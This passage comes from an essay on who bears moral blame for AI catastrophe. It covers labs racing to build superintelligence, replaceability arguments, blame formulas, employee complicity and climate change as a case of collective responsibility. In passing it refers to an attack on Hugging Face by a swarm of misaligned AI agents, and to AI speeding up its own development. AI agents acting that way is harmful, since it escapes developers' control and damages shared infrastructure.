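Legal measures can affect such a disaster only if they come before it. One such measure is an injunction, which LASST and California are both seeking. On 28 September Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court, in a suit he had brought in June, to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Judges may hesitate to halt a company's work over a harm that has not happened, especially when experts disagree about how likely it is. Legislatures have more freedom and could require insurance or an outside inspection before a dangerous test begins. But Weil notes that most existing and proposed AI rules take effect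 only when a company releases its system to the public, so they would not have applied to the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

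## The companies racing to build superintelligence: whether "someone else will" is an excuse

OpenAI answered California's lawsuit partly by pointing to the other major AI labs. AI companies also point to one another when people ask why they are trying to build something they think could kill everyone. Their leaders say that if one company stopped, another would carry on, probably with less care. This is the replaceability excuse, the claim that one does no wrong if someone else would have done the same thing. If this excuse is sound, several companies could cause a catastrophe by racing one another, and none would be to blame.

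### What the builders have said

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some builders have since guessed at the odds of disaster. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in February 2025 that there was a 20% chance of annihilation. That September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at an Axios event that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction.

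At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed slowing down but said they could not because of "geopolitical adversaries", according to Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*. That month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

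In February Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Press reports said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic could fairly answer that pausing alone might only let someone less careful take the lead. But a company with a big lead can pause without falling behind, so the new policy applies mainly when pausing requires little sacrifice. The old pledge had also given rivals some reason to think Anthropic would stop if they did.

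In July, Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signatories wrote that society might need the option of taking more time to deal with emerging risks, but that companies faced intense competitive pressure.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly,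 so they had to build superintelligence first.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He thought the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported the exchange.

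Four days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. But he did not want to stop, because stopping would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step.

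Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding a product would do little about the danger that worries Hubinger, because a company could lose control of a system it had never released. Neither reply endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

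In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic believed it was possible to build AI safely and would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. He also argued that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and rejected the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. The argument for blaming the makers assumes something close to this. If Anthropic's choices can make the risk very small, a catastrophe that followed from bad choices would not simply be bad luck.

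### Glover's weapons scientist and Parfit's gunmen

People used the excuse that "someone else will" long before AI. When the British Parliament debated abolishing the slave trade in 1792, some members argued that other countries would take over Britain's share. The prime minister, William Pitt, answered that the trade would never end if every nation waited for the others.

In 1975 the British philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover took this excuse more seriously than many moralists do. If refusing changed nothing, the scientist would avoid taking part in the work but wouldn't save anyone. But people who say their choice makes no difference often overlook its side effects. A refusal may encourage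 colleagues to refuse, and a respected scientist who accepts makes the work look respectable.

A leading AI company's choices have much larger side effects than one scientist's. Amodei relies on such effects to justify Anthropic's existence. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete with it. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of these practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few people do. He also concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. A company with this much influence cannot claim that its decision to race makes no difference.

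Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, rejected the excuse even for acts that have no side effects. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If this cleared them, neither would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. To avoid including bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

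Suppose four companies could each build an unaligned superintelligence, and each would do so if the other three stopped. No company can prevent the disaster by dropping out alone, but all four can prevent it by dropping out together, so all four belong to Parfit's group. If a Chinese laboratory would also go ahead, the group grows to five and still includes the original four.

Anthropic, however, mainly claims that the world is safer with it than it would be without it, not that its involvement makes no difference. Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this advice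 ignored the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what we fail to stop others doing.

Many people would still forgive George for taking the job, because he would do it slowly. A careful AI company has less freedom to work slowly. If it wants to build superintelligence before its careless rivals, it has to work about as fast as they do, and it may have to raise as much money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

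### A formula that gives replaceable people little blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure blame on a scale from 0 to 1. They begin with the difference that an act makes to the probability of a bad outcome:

d = P(outcome if the person does the act) − P(outcome if the person does the alternative)

If the alternative would have been just as likely to lead to the outcome, or more likely, d is zero. They then make an allowance for cost, since people seldom blame a man for failing to save a stranger by giving up his own life:

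Degree of blameworthiness = d × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. Whoever applies the formula chooses N, and a larger N gives cost less weight. If the alternative costs no more than the act, the extra cost is zero. The person's degree of blameworthiness for the outcome is the highest result across all alternatives.

Suppose a company's attempt to build superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If nobody else could build it, refusing would remove the risk, so the company's degree of blameworthiness would be 0.10, ignoring the cost of refusing. If there were instead a 95% chance that an equally dangerous rival would take its place, refusing would lower the risk only to 9.5%, and the company's degree of blameworthiness would fall to 0.005, a twentieth of what it was. If refusing would also cost the company half of N,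 that figure would halve to 0.0025.

The formula therefore seems to support the replaceability excuse. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also discuss Suzy, who breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. On their definition of causation, Suzy caused the bottle to break, because Billy did not throw. Yet if she had been certain that he would throw if she didn't, her degree of blameworthiness would be zero. Most people would still expect Suzy, not Billy, to apologise to the bottle's owner.

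Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed a similar problem with groups. In one of their examples, many fishermen take too many fish and the stocks collapse. Each justifiably expected the others to overfish, so each gets a very low score, possibly much less than an equal share. As a group they score close to 1, because together they could have saved the fish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that people judge each fisherman both as an individual and as a member of the group, but they leave open how to divide the group's score among its members. AI companies are in much the same position. In the example above, each company scores 0.005, while the whole industry scores 0.10 if the companies could have refused together.

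The formula also protects a company less than it first appears to, because quitting is only one of the alternatives. Suppose the company could keep building but also campaign for a binding agreement between all the builders, with a one in five chance of success, and the agreement would halve the risk from 10% to 5%. On average the campaign lowers the risk by one percentage point, so a company that doesn't campaign scores 0.01, twice its score for failing to quit. A company that already campaigns sincerely gets credit for it under the formula. Amodei's essays count in Anthropic's favour here, provided that its lobbyists ask for the same things.

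A company also can't lower its blame score just by being sure that its rivals will go ahead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge it by what it ought to have believed, as Clifford judged the shipowner, so it needs evidence of what its rivals would do before it relies on that as an excuse.

### When a careful builder makes things safer

Anthropic's claim to reduce the overall risk can be tested with a simple model. Suppose there are only two builders, and the numbers are invented. If the careful builder finishes first, the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If the careless one does, it is 20%. The careless builder will go ahead whatever happens, so the risk is 20% if the careful one stays out. If the careful builder joins, each finishes first half the time, but the competition makes both of them hurry and adds r percentage points to both risks:

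Risk if the careful builder joins = ½ × (10 + r) + ½ × (20 + r) = 15 + r

Joining therefore helps only if r is below 5.

| Points added by racing (r) | Risk if the careful builder stays out | Risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 17% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 20% | 23% |

The threshold depends on the careful builder's chance of finishing first and on how much more careful it really is. If it would finish first only one time in five, joining helps only if r is below 2. If it would finish first half the time but its own risk were 18%, r would have to be below 1. A company can easily overestimate its own carefulness, and its staff are especially unlikely to correct the mistake.

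Amodei would say that the model leaves out the Race to the Top. Suppose that by joining, the careful builder also gets the careless one to adopt better safeguards that lower the careless one's risk by 4 points. The total is then 13 + r, and joining helps as long as r is below 7. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices. He thinks this is a poor exchange because even Anthropic's standards are still badly inadequate. He also points out, as Amodei admits, that a company can influence the others without being in the lead. A careful company could therefore follow slightly behind and keep much of its good influence while adding less to r.

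The most important assumption is that the careless builder will certainly go ahead. Suppose instead that there is a one in four chance it would stop if it had no serious competitor, perhaps because its investors would be less impatient or a government would step in. The risk if the careful builder stays out is then 15%, and joining cannot reduce it even if racing adds no risk.

Nobody has measured r or the chance that a rival would stop, and the people who estimate them usually want to build. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei therefore has a stake in the answer, as Fouchier did when he estimated the risk from his own flu laboratory. Amodei may still be sincere, and he may be right about the numbers.

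If joining lowers the risk from 20% to 17%, the careful builder has a good justification for joining, because everyone is safer than they would otherwise have been, including those who never agreed to the risk. But the builder still has a duty to support anything that would lower the risk further, and it has to leave the race if r turns out to be 8. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Outsiders could check this promise more easily if the company said in advance what evidence would lead it to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also ask who has the authority to stop the work, and whether that person has ever used or tested that authority.

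### Whether the others would really carry on

In January, Mowshowitz criticised Amodei in *On The Adolescence of Technology* for committing to race on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. By September, several of those others had said publicly that they wanted to slow down. A company that races only because it expects its rivals to race might stop if it could trust them to stop too, and its rivals may be waiting for the same assurance. In that situation, the excuse that nobody will ever stop helps keep the race going.

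The companies do face obstacles to slowing down. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a company can slow only itself, so one that paused alone could lose its place without making the world safer. Amodei adds that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". If governments prevent companies from coordinating, they bear much of the blame for the race.

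In American discussions, the rival that is expected never to stop is usually China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against the theft of AI models. If such measures work, they weaken the excuse, because American companies can slow down more safely when their rival has fewer chips. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mistakes about a rival can also last a long time. The Manhattan Project scientists kept racing a German bomb programme after it had mostly given up.

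A treaty would also need a way to catch cheats. The United States and the Soviet Union managed this in 1987 by agreeing to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. Software may be harder to inspect than missiles, but Amodei's embedded evaluators would at least give American companies some experience of inspection.

### What an employee is to blame for

Most people building advanced AI do not run companies, and "someone else will" is a better excuse for an ordinary employee than for a chief executive. If a junior engineer resigns, the company may fill the post within weeks and build the same system just as fast. A researcher with rare skills is harder to replace, so the excuse is weakest for the people companies pay the most.

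Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, wrote in 1980 about the problem of many hands in government, where officials often make decisions together. He rejected both blaming only the person at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, because either can excuse people who knew what was happening and could have acted. He wanted to judge each official by what they did and knew.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer that gave several patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. Programming errors, poor safety design and inadequate testing contributed. Nissenbaum warned that when people cannot find a single culprit, they may conclude that nobody has to answer for the harm, although several people may each be partly responsible.

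Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that before a company takes an important step, it should record who made the decision, who objected and what the objectors said. The public would learn who made the decision, but only an outside supervisor would know the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object safely. They compare this protection to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory without being punished. Such a record would make Thompson's approach much easier to apply, because investigators would not have to reconstruct years later who had known what.

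Even with perfect records, we would still have to decide how much blame a small contribution deserves. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people share responsibility for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, however little difference they make. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part. The city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind, but Kutz thought each was accountable for the destruction because each had joined in a plan to bring it about.

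On this view, a pretraining researcher cannot excuse himself by saying that the model would have been nearly as capable without his work. But unlike the bomber crews, who meant to burn a city, AI researchers don't mean to cause a catastrophe. They intend to take part in building a superintelligence, so at most they share responsibility for the risk the project imposes on others. Someone who joined to work on translation software, and has no idea what another department is doing, bears much less of that responsibility.

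Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offered a more graduated account in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They weigh how bad the main wrong is, how much a person contributes to it, what the person knows and whether the person shares the wrongdoers' purpose. They discuss aid workers who fed Rwandan refugees in Zaire after the genocide of 1994. The killers had taken control of the camps, and the aid helped them keep it. Some workers left in protest, and others stayed for the sake of the refugees. Lepora and Goodin hold that helping wrongdoers always counts against an act, but that the act can still be right if it does enough good.

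Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, although they largely agree about the danger. Hubinger works on making the models safer, and if he resigned, his replacement might be less able or less outspoken. His presence may also help Anthropic in ways he doesn't intend, by attracting recruits and customers who would hesitate to deal with a company without someone like him. Safety work can also speed up the race, since a company can sell a well-behaved model sooner. Whether he should stay depends on whether the good he does outweighs these effects. It counts in his favour that he told the public his employer had no plan.

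By resigning, Coxon gave up whatever influence he had inside the company and gained some outside it. Alberto thinks the resignation brought worries about AI safety into the mainstream, days before Amodei published his essay. But Coxon's example does not show that every worried researcher should leave. A fiftieth resignation probably won't make the news as the first did, and if all the worried researchers left, those who remained would be the ones least likely to object. Coxon himself did not tell his former colleagues that they all had to resign, but asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

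An employee may not always know whether he stays because he has real influence or because of the salary. He could write down what would make him leave, show it to a friend outside the company, and check a year later whether he has kept to it.

### Whom the experts hold responsible

In *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, Hedlund and Persson (2025) interviewed people with some influence over AI at research institutes, companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and campaign groups. The interviews covered forward-looking responsibility for keeping AI safe and democratic. The interviewees disagreed about how to distribute this responsibility, but many treated influence as an important basis for assigning it. Several preferred to talk about the concrete measures that responsibility would require.

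*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with 24 kinds of risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). They answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. For nearly every risk, developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5, and governments and regulators received similarly high ratings. Members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

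One of the 24 risks was the race itself. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments added no new precautions, and about 7% if they took practical and affordable ones. A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not estimates of human extinction.

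The survey's report describes the race as a collective-action problem. A company that slows down bears the whole burden, while the safety benefits go to everyone. This helps explain why the experts also gave governments so much responsibility. But they did not expect less of the companies because of this problem, and they evidently did not see competitive pressure as an excuse.

These results are better evidence about who should prevent harm than about who would deserve blame for it. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, so a regulator with great power to prevent a disaster could receive a 5 without having done anything wrong. The experts may also have been too quick to assign duties to institutions they don't work for. Still, both studies connect responsibility with influence, and a company that presents itself as an industry leader cannot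 easily deny having influence.

### Builders who think the danger is overstated

Some builders don't need the excuse that someone else will build it, because they don't believe AI threatens humanity. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has called the idea preposterous. Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies, wrote in 2023 that AI is not alive and has no wish to kill anyone. In another essay that year, he argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths it could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". On this view, building advanced AI is blameless, and refusing to build it may be wrong.

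If the danger is negligible, LeCun is right that the builders need no excuse. A disagreement of this kind is also a reason to distrust confident estimates on either side. But someone who merely thinks the risk is lower than Hubinger does still needs an excuse. The Delphi report cites a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI at roughly 3% this century. That is far below Hubinger's figure, but it would still be an extraordinary risk for a private company to take with other people's lives.

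AI developers who sincerely doubt that the danger is large, and have listened to the evidence against their view, have a better defence than those who believe it is large and build anyway. Only those who hold that doubt can use this defence. A company whose own alignment researcher puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% should not use it in its advertising.

Andreessen's charge of murder is much too strong, because a company that declines to build a medical AI has not given anyone the disease. The replaceability excuse also weakens his argument, since it reduces a builder's credit for benefits as well as its blame for harm. If a rival would soon have found the same cure, the company that stayed out of the race has at most delayed it.

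## Climate change: whether humanity as a whole can be at fault

Only a small number of companies are racing to build superintelligence, but if one of them caused a catastrophe, some people would probably say that humanity had brought it on itself. Climate change is the best-studied harm for which humanity as a whole might be to blame, because billions of people have contributed to it by driving, heating their homes and eating beef. If humanity as a whole is not to blame even for climate change, it can hardly be to blame for a machine that far fewer people helped to build.

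### Whether a single drive harms anyone

Suppose a man takes a fuel-hungry car out on a sunny Sunday just for fun. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) went through the moral principles that might forbid this and found none he could defend. The most obvious is that people should not cause harm. But the drive is not necessary for any flood or drought, since the same ones would happen if he stayed at home. It is not sufficient either, because one car's fumes would do nothing if nobody else burned fuel. Sinnott-Armstrong compared the drive to emptying a quart of water into a river that heavy rain is about to flood anyway.

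Sinnott-Armstrong still allowed that it is morally better not to waste fuel, and that people might be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving. He also thought that governments have a duty to deal with climate change and that citizens should press them to do so.

Derek Parfit, who imagined the two gunmen, also imagined a thousand torturers. Each presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small for them to notice. No single press is necessary or sufficient for anybody's agony, but together the presses cause it. If the driver passes Sinnott-Armstrong's test, the torturers would seem to pass it too. Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that the torturers mean to hurt people, whereas the driver only wants an afternoon out. That is a good reason to blame the driver much less, but it does not show that he does no harm.

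### How much harm one person's emissions do

The philosopher John Nolt tried to put a number on this harm. According to Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, Nolt estimated that the average American is responsible for about one two-billionth of total emissions, and that climate change might kill or seriously harm two billion people over the next thousand years:

1 ÷ 2 billion × 2 billion people = 1 person

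The Grantham Centre for Sustainable Futures' *Calculating individual contributions to climate change* gives his result as one or two future people. Kawall objects that a tiny share in harming each of two billion people is not as bad as harming one person outright. Similarly, stealing a penny from each of a million people seems less bad than stealing £10,000 from one of them. The objection is weaker for deaths, because nobody can lose one two-billionth of a life the way they can lose a penny. If the share is a tiny chance of making the difference between life and death for each person, the chances still add up to one expected death.

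Other estimates are mostly lower but not trivial. Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*, tentatively estimated that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of about half a year if the world responds fairly strongly to climate change, and by six or seven years if it responds very weakly. The same year, Daniel Bressler calculated that each additional 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide would cause one temperature-related death by 2100. That is what 3.5 Americans or 146 Nigerians emit in their lifetimes, according to State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site.

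Bressler's figure also allows a rough estimate of the harm done by the Sunday drive. A 25-mile trip in an ordinary American car emits about 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so it would take about 443,000 such trips to cause one death. If the person who died lost 20 years of life, each trip would shorten somebody's life by about 24 minutes on average. The driver will never know whose, and perhaps most trips harm nobody while a few do great harm. But he can't tell which kind he is taking, so the average is a reasonable guide to the harm he risks.

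But these figures are a poor guide to blame, because an average American's emissions include a share of what power stations, factories and the armed forces emit, and she could have prevented very little of that by herself.

### Ninety producers

Heede (2013), in *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions to fossil fuel and cement*, traced emissions to the organisations that supplied the fuel instead of the people who burned it. He collected production records going back to 1854, calculated how much carbon the fuel contained, and subtracted the part that went into products such as road oil and wax. He added other emissions, such as methane leaks and the carbon dioxide released in making cement. Ninety producers accounted for 63% of the world's industrial emissions of carbon dioxide and methane between 1751 and 2010. Carbon Majors, a database that continues his work, now covers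 180 producers and 69% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement since 1750.

Counting 90 producers makes responsibility look more concentrated than it is. Nine of the producers, all current or former centrally planned states, accounted for about a third of the emissions Heede traced. The ten largest investor-owned companies accounted for about 16% of the world total.

Nolt and Heede often count the same tonne of carbon dioxide, Nolt for the driver who burned the petrol and Heede for the company that sold it. Counting it twice would be a mistake in an inventory of emissions, but blame need not be divided up, as the Uber case showed. Producers sold people something they wanted and often needed. But a large producer decided how much to invest in new oil fields and could foresee the combined effect of its sales, while each driver controlled only his own car. In the mid-2000s BP,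 one of the companies on Heede's list, ran advertisements encouraging people to work out their own carbon footprints. The advice was reasonable, but it drew attention away from the decisions that BP controlled.

Rich countries have also pleaded ignorance, arguing that they could not be responsible for emissions before 1990, when the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change first warned of global warming. Heede answers that scientists had published many warnings before then, including one from the American president's own advisers in 1965. Even if the plea were sound, it would excuse little more than half of the emissions he traced, because half of them date from 1986 or later.

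### Whether strangers can be to blame together

In 1970 the American philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people could be morally responsible for something. In her best-known case, strangers in a subway carriage watch one man beat another to death. None of them could stop him alone, but two or more together very probably could, without serious injury to themselves. Held thought the strangers were to blame as a group if any reasonable person could see what they ought to do together. If that was not obvious, she thought they could still be to blame for failing to organise themselves and decide what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), most philosophers who believe in collective responsibility would not extend it to a group with no way of making decisions.

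Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, explains why causing harm by doing nothing is not enough for blame. Suppose a man dies under a girder that any two people could have lifted. Every pair of people in the world is equally involved in his death, in the sense that he would have lived if they had lifted it. But it would be absurd to blame a couple in another country who had never heard of him. Petersson would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly chose not to. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* similarly argues that strangers can be to blame for failing to team up if they had the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should do together.

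Humanity as a whole does not meet these conditions. It includes babies, farmers who have never owned a car, and people who have spent their lives campaigning against fossil fuels. Even among adults who know about climate change, many don't know what everyone should do about it together, and governments have argued over that question for more than thirty years.

Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, reaches a similar conclusion about duties. She relies on the principles that only agents can have duties and that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. The passengers in the subway carriage are not a single agent, but they can talk to one another, agree on a goal and see whether the others are helping, so each of them can hold a duty jointly with the others. The world's population cannot do any of this at present, so she concludes that it has no joint duty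 to stop climate change. Smaller groups may have one, and people may also have duties to set up organisations that can act.

It seems that humanity cannot be blamed for failing to do something it had no duty to do. *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020), however, argues that a group can be collectively responsible without having broken a collective duty. Even if this is true of some groups, humanity includes newborn babies, who have done nothing wrong, so any blame must fall on a smaller group than the whole species.

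### Companies and states as agents

Some groups are much better organised than a carriage full of strangers. The philosopher Peter French held that a company or state can be responsible as a body because it has procedures for making decisions, enforces its own standards of conduct, and gives its members roles with defined powers. A company remains the same company even if all its members change, so it can still answer for what it did before any of its present employees joined.

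A group agent can even make a decision that most of its leaders oppose. Suppose an oil company's three directors agree that it should open a new field only if the field will be profitable and its emissions are acceptable.

| Director | Will it be profitable? | Are the emissions acceptable? | Should the company open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
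| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the company's rules require a separate vote on each of the first two questions, the company will open the field even though two of its three directors think it should not. Christian List and Philip Pettit use such cases to argue that a group's judgments are not simply the sum of its members' judgments. This does not excuse the directors, since they could have changed the rules or refused to follow them.

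List and Pettit hold that a group agent is to blame if it faced a serious moral choice, could know that it was doing wrong, and had control over what it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the last condition the hardest to satisfy, because a company acts only through people, who seem to be the ones in control. List and Pettit answer that the company and its people can both be in control. For example, a company's policy may ensure that somebody drills the well, while an engineer decides how to do it.

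Some philosophers still reject collective blame. In 1948 H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous", because he thought nobody could be guilty of what another person did. His objection is strong against blaming a company's receptionist for its oil fields, but weaker against saying that the company did wrong and then asking separately what each director and employee did. We need to ask what each person did anyway, because of the problem of many hands inside companies.

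Humanity has no board, no enforced code of conduct and no defined roles, so it is not a group agent. The United Nations comes closest to being a body that acts for everyone, but it is an organisation of states and generally cannot force them to cut their emissions.

### The International Court of Justice on climate duties

States, however, are organised enough to have duties. *Distributing States' Duties* (Collins, 2015) treats them as group agents, and international law has long done much the same. On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, unanimously advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate. Some of these duties come from treaties such as the Paris Agreement. Others come from customary law, which requires all states, including those that have not signed a climate treaty, to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the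 environment.

The court found that polluters can be held responsible even though there are many of them. It noted that scientists can work out each state's contribution to total emissions, past and present, and said that an injured state could bring a claim against any state that had broken its duties. A state may be at fault for failing to regulate private companies, or for granting oil licences and subsidies. A state that has broken its duties may have to stop and repair the damage, if the link between its wrongdoing and the damage is direct and certain enough.

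The opinion is not binding, and the court did not find any particular state at fault. But it shows how to assign responsibility for a harm with billions of contributors. The court asked what each state could reasonably have been expected to do, and did not need to ask whether that state could have prevented climate change alone. A government that ignores its own duties therefore cannot escape blame, as Sinnott-Armstrong's driver could, by pointing out that the floods would have come anyway.

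### Three principles for sharing the work

Philosophers and governments have mainly appealed to three principles for dividing the cost of cutting emissions and protecting people from the warming that has already happened.

One principle is that those who contributed most to the problem should do most to solve it. Before the Kyoto climate agreement of 1997, Brazil proposed dividing the burden according to how much each country's past emissions had raised the temperature. This resembles the ordinary rule that people should clean up their own mess, but it is harder to apply when those who made the mess are dead or could not have known they were making it.

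Under the second principle, those who benefited should pay, even if they did nothing wrong. A young German did not build the coal-fired factories that made her country rich, but she has better schools and hospitals because of them. Heede applies this principle to fuel producers, their investors and the states behind them, which have gained a great deal from selling oil, gas and coal. Critics ask why someone should pay for a benefit she never asked for and could not have refused.

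Under the third principle, those most able to help should do so. This directs help to where it will do the most good, and no one has to work out who emitted what in 1890. But a rich country with clean industry could have to pay more than a poorer one that had polluted heavily, which seems unfair to the rich country.

The three principles often identify the same countries, because countries that industrialised early have usually emitted a lot, grown rich and kept the means to act. The choice of principle matters more for a country like Kuwait, which has grown rich by selling oil that people in other countries mostly burned.

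### Persson and Hedlund apply the climate debate to AI

In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) asked how far ordinary individuals are responsible for guiding the development of AI. They later interviewed people with influence over AI about the same subject. The paper covers only forward-looking responsibility and takes five principles from the climate debate: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. It places contribution under desert and does not treat having benefited as a separate principle.

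Desert needs some adjustment, because a duty to repair harm makes little sense before the harm has happened. Persson and Hedlund suggest counting the risks and possible benefits that people are creating. This gives the largest duties to companies, governments and people who work on AI. It also fits the argument from the flu case that imposing a risk can be wrong before anyone is hurt.

Ability points to much the same people. It also limits all the other principles, since nobody can have a duty to do something they can't do. But people can become more able to act. Persson and Hedlund think that if there are good reasons for a group to have more influence over AI, its members may have a duty to learn about the subject, and others may have a duty to help them.

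Persson and Hedlund differ most from the climate debate in how they treat need. Negotiators usually ask less of poor countries, because cutting emissions is expensive. Persson and Hedlund warn against excusing vulnerable people from responsibility for AI in the same way, because that could become a reason to exclude them from decisions. They argue that responsibility must come with influence. It would be irrational, for example, for a club to make its board responsible for the accounts but forbid it to make any financial decisions.

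This is a useful test for companies that tell customers to use AI responsibly. If a customer can choose what to ask a chatbot but has no say in how the company trains its next model, she is responsible for her questions but hardly at all for the model. The company could make her more responsible for the model only by giving her more power over it, which few companies are likely to do.

The principle that those who benefit should pay could also apply to AI, although Persson and Hedlund do not develop it. Most of the benefits promised from superintelligence lie in the future, so at present the principle would mainly apply to founders, investors and highly paid staff, and to a small extent to customers, who already get useful work from existing systems.

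### Customers, investors, voters and governments

Nolt's method gives strange results for AI. Suppose a company earns $24 billion a year, and its work adds one percentage point to the chance that all 8 billion people die. These figures are invented. A customer who pays $240 a year supplies one hundred-millionth of the company's income. Her share of the expected deaths would be:

1 ÷ 100 million × 1% × 8 billion people = 0.8 deaths

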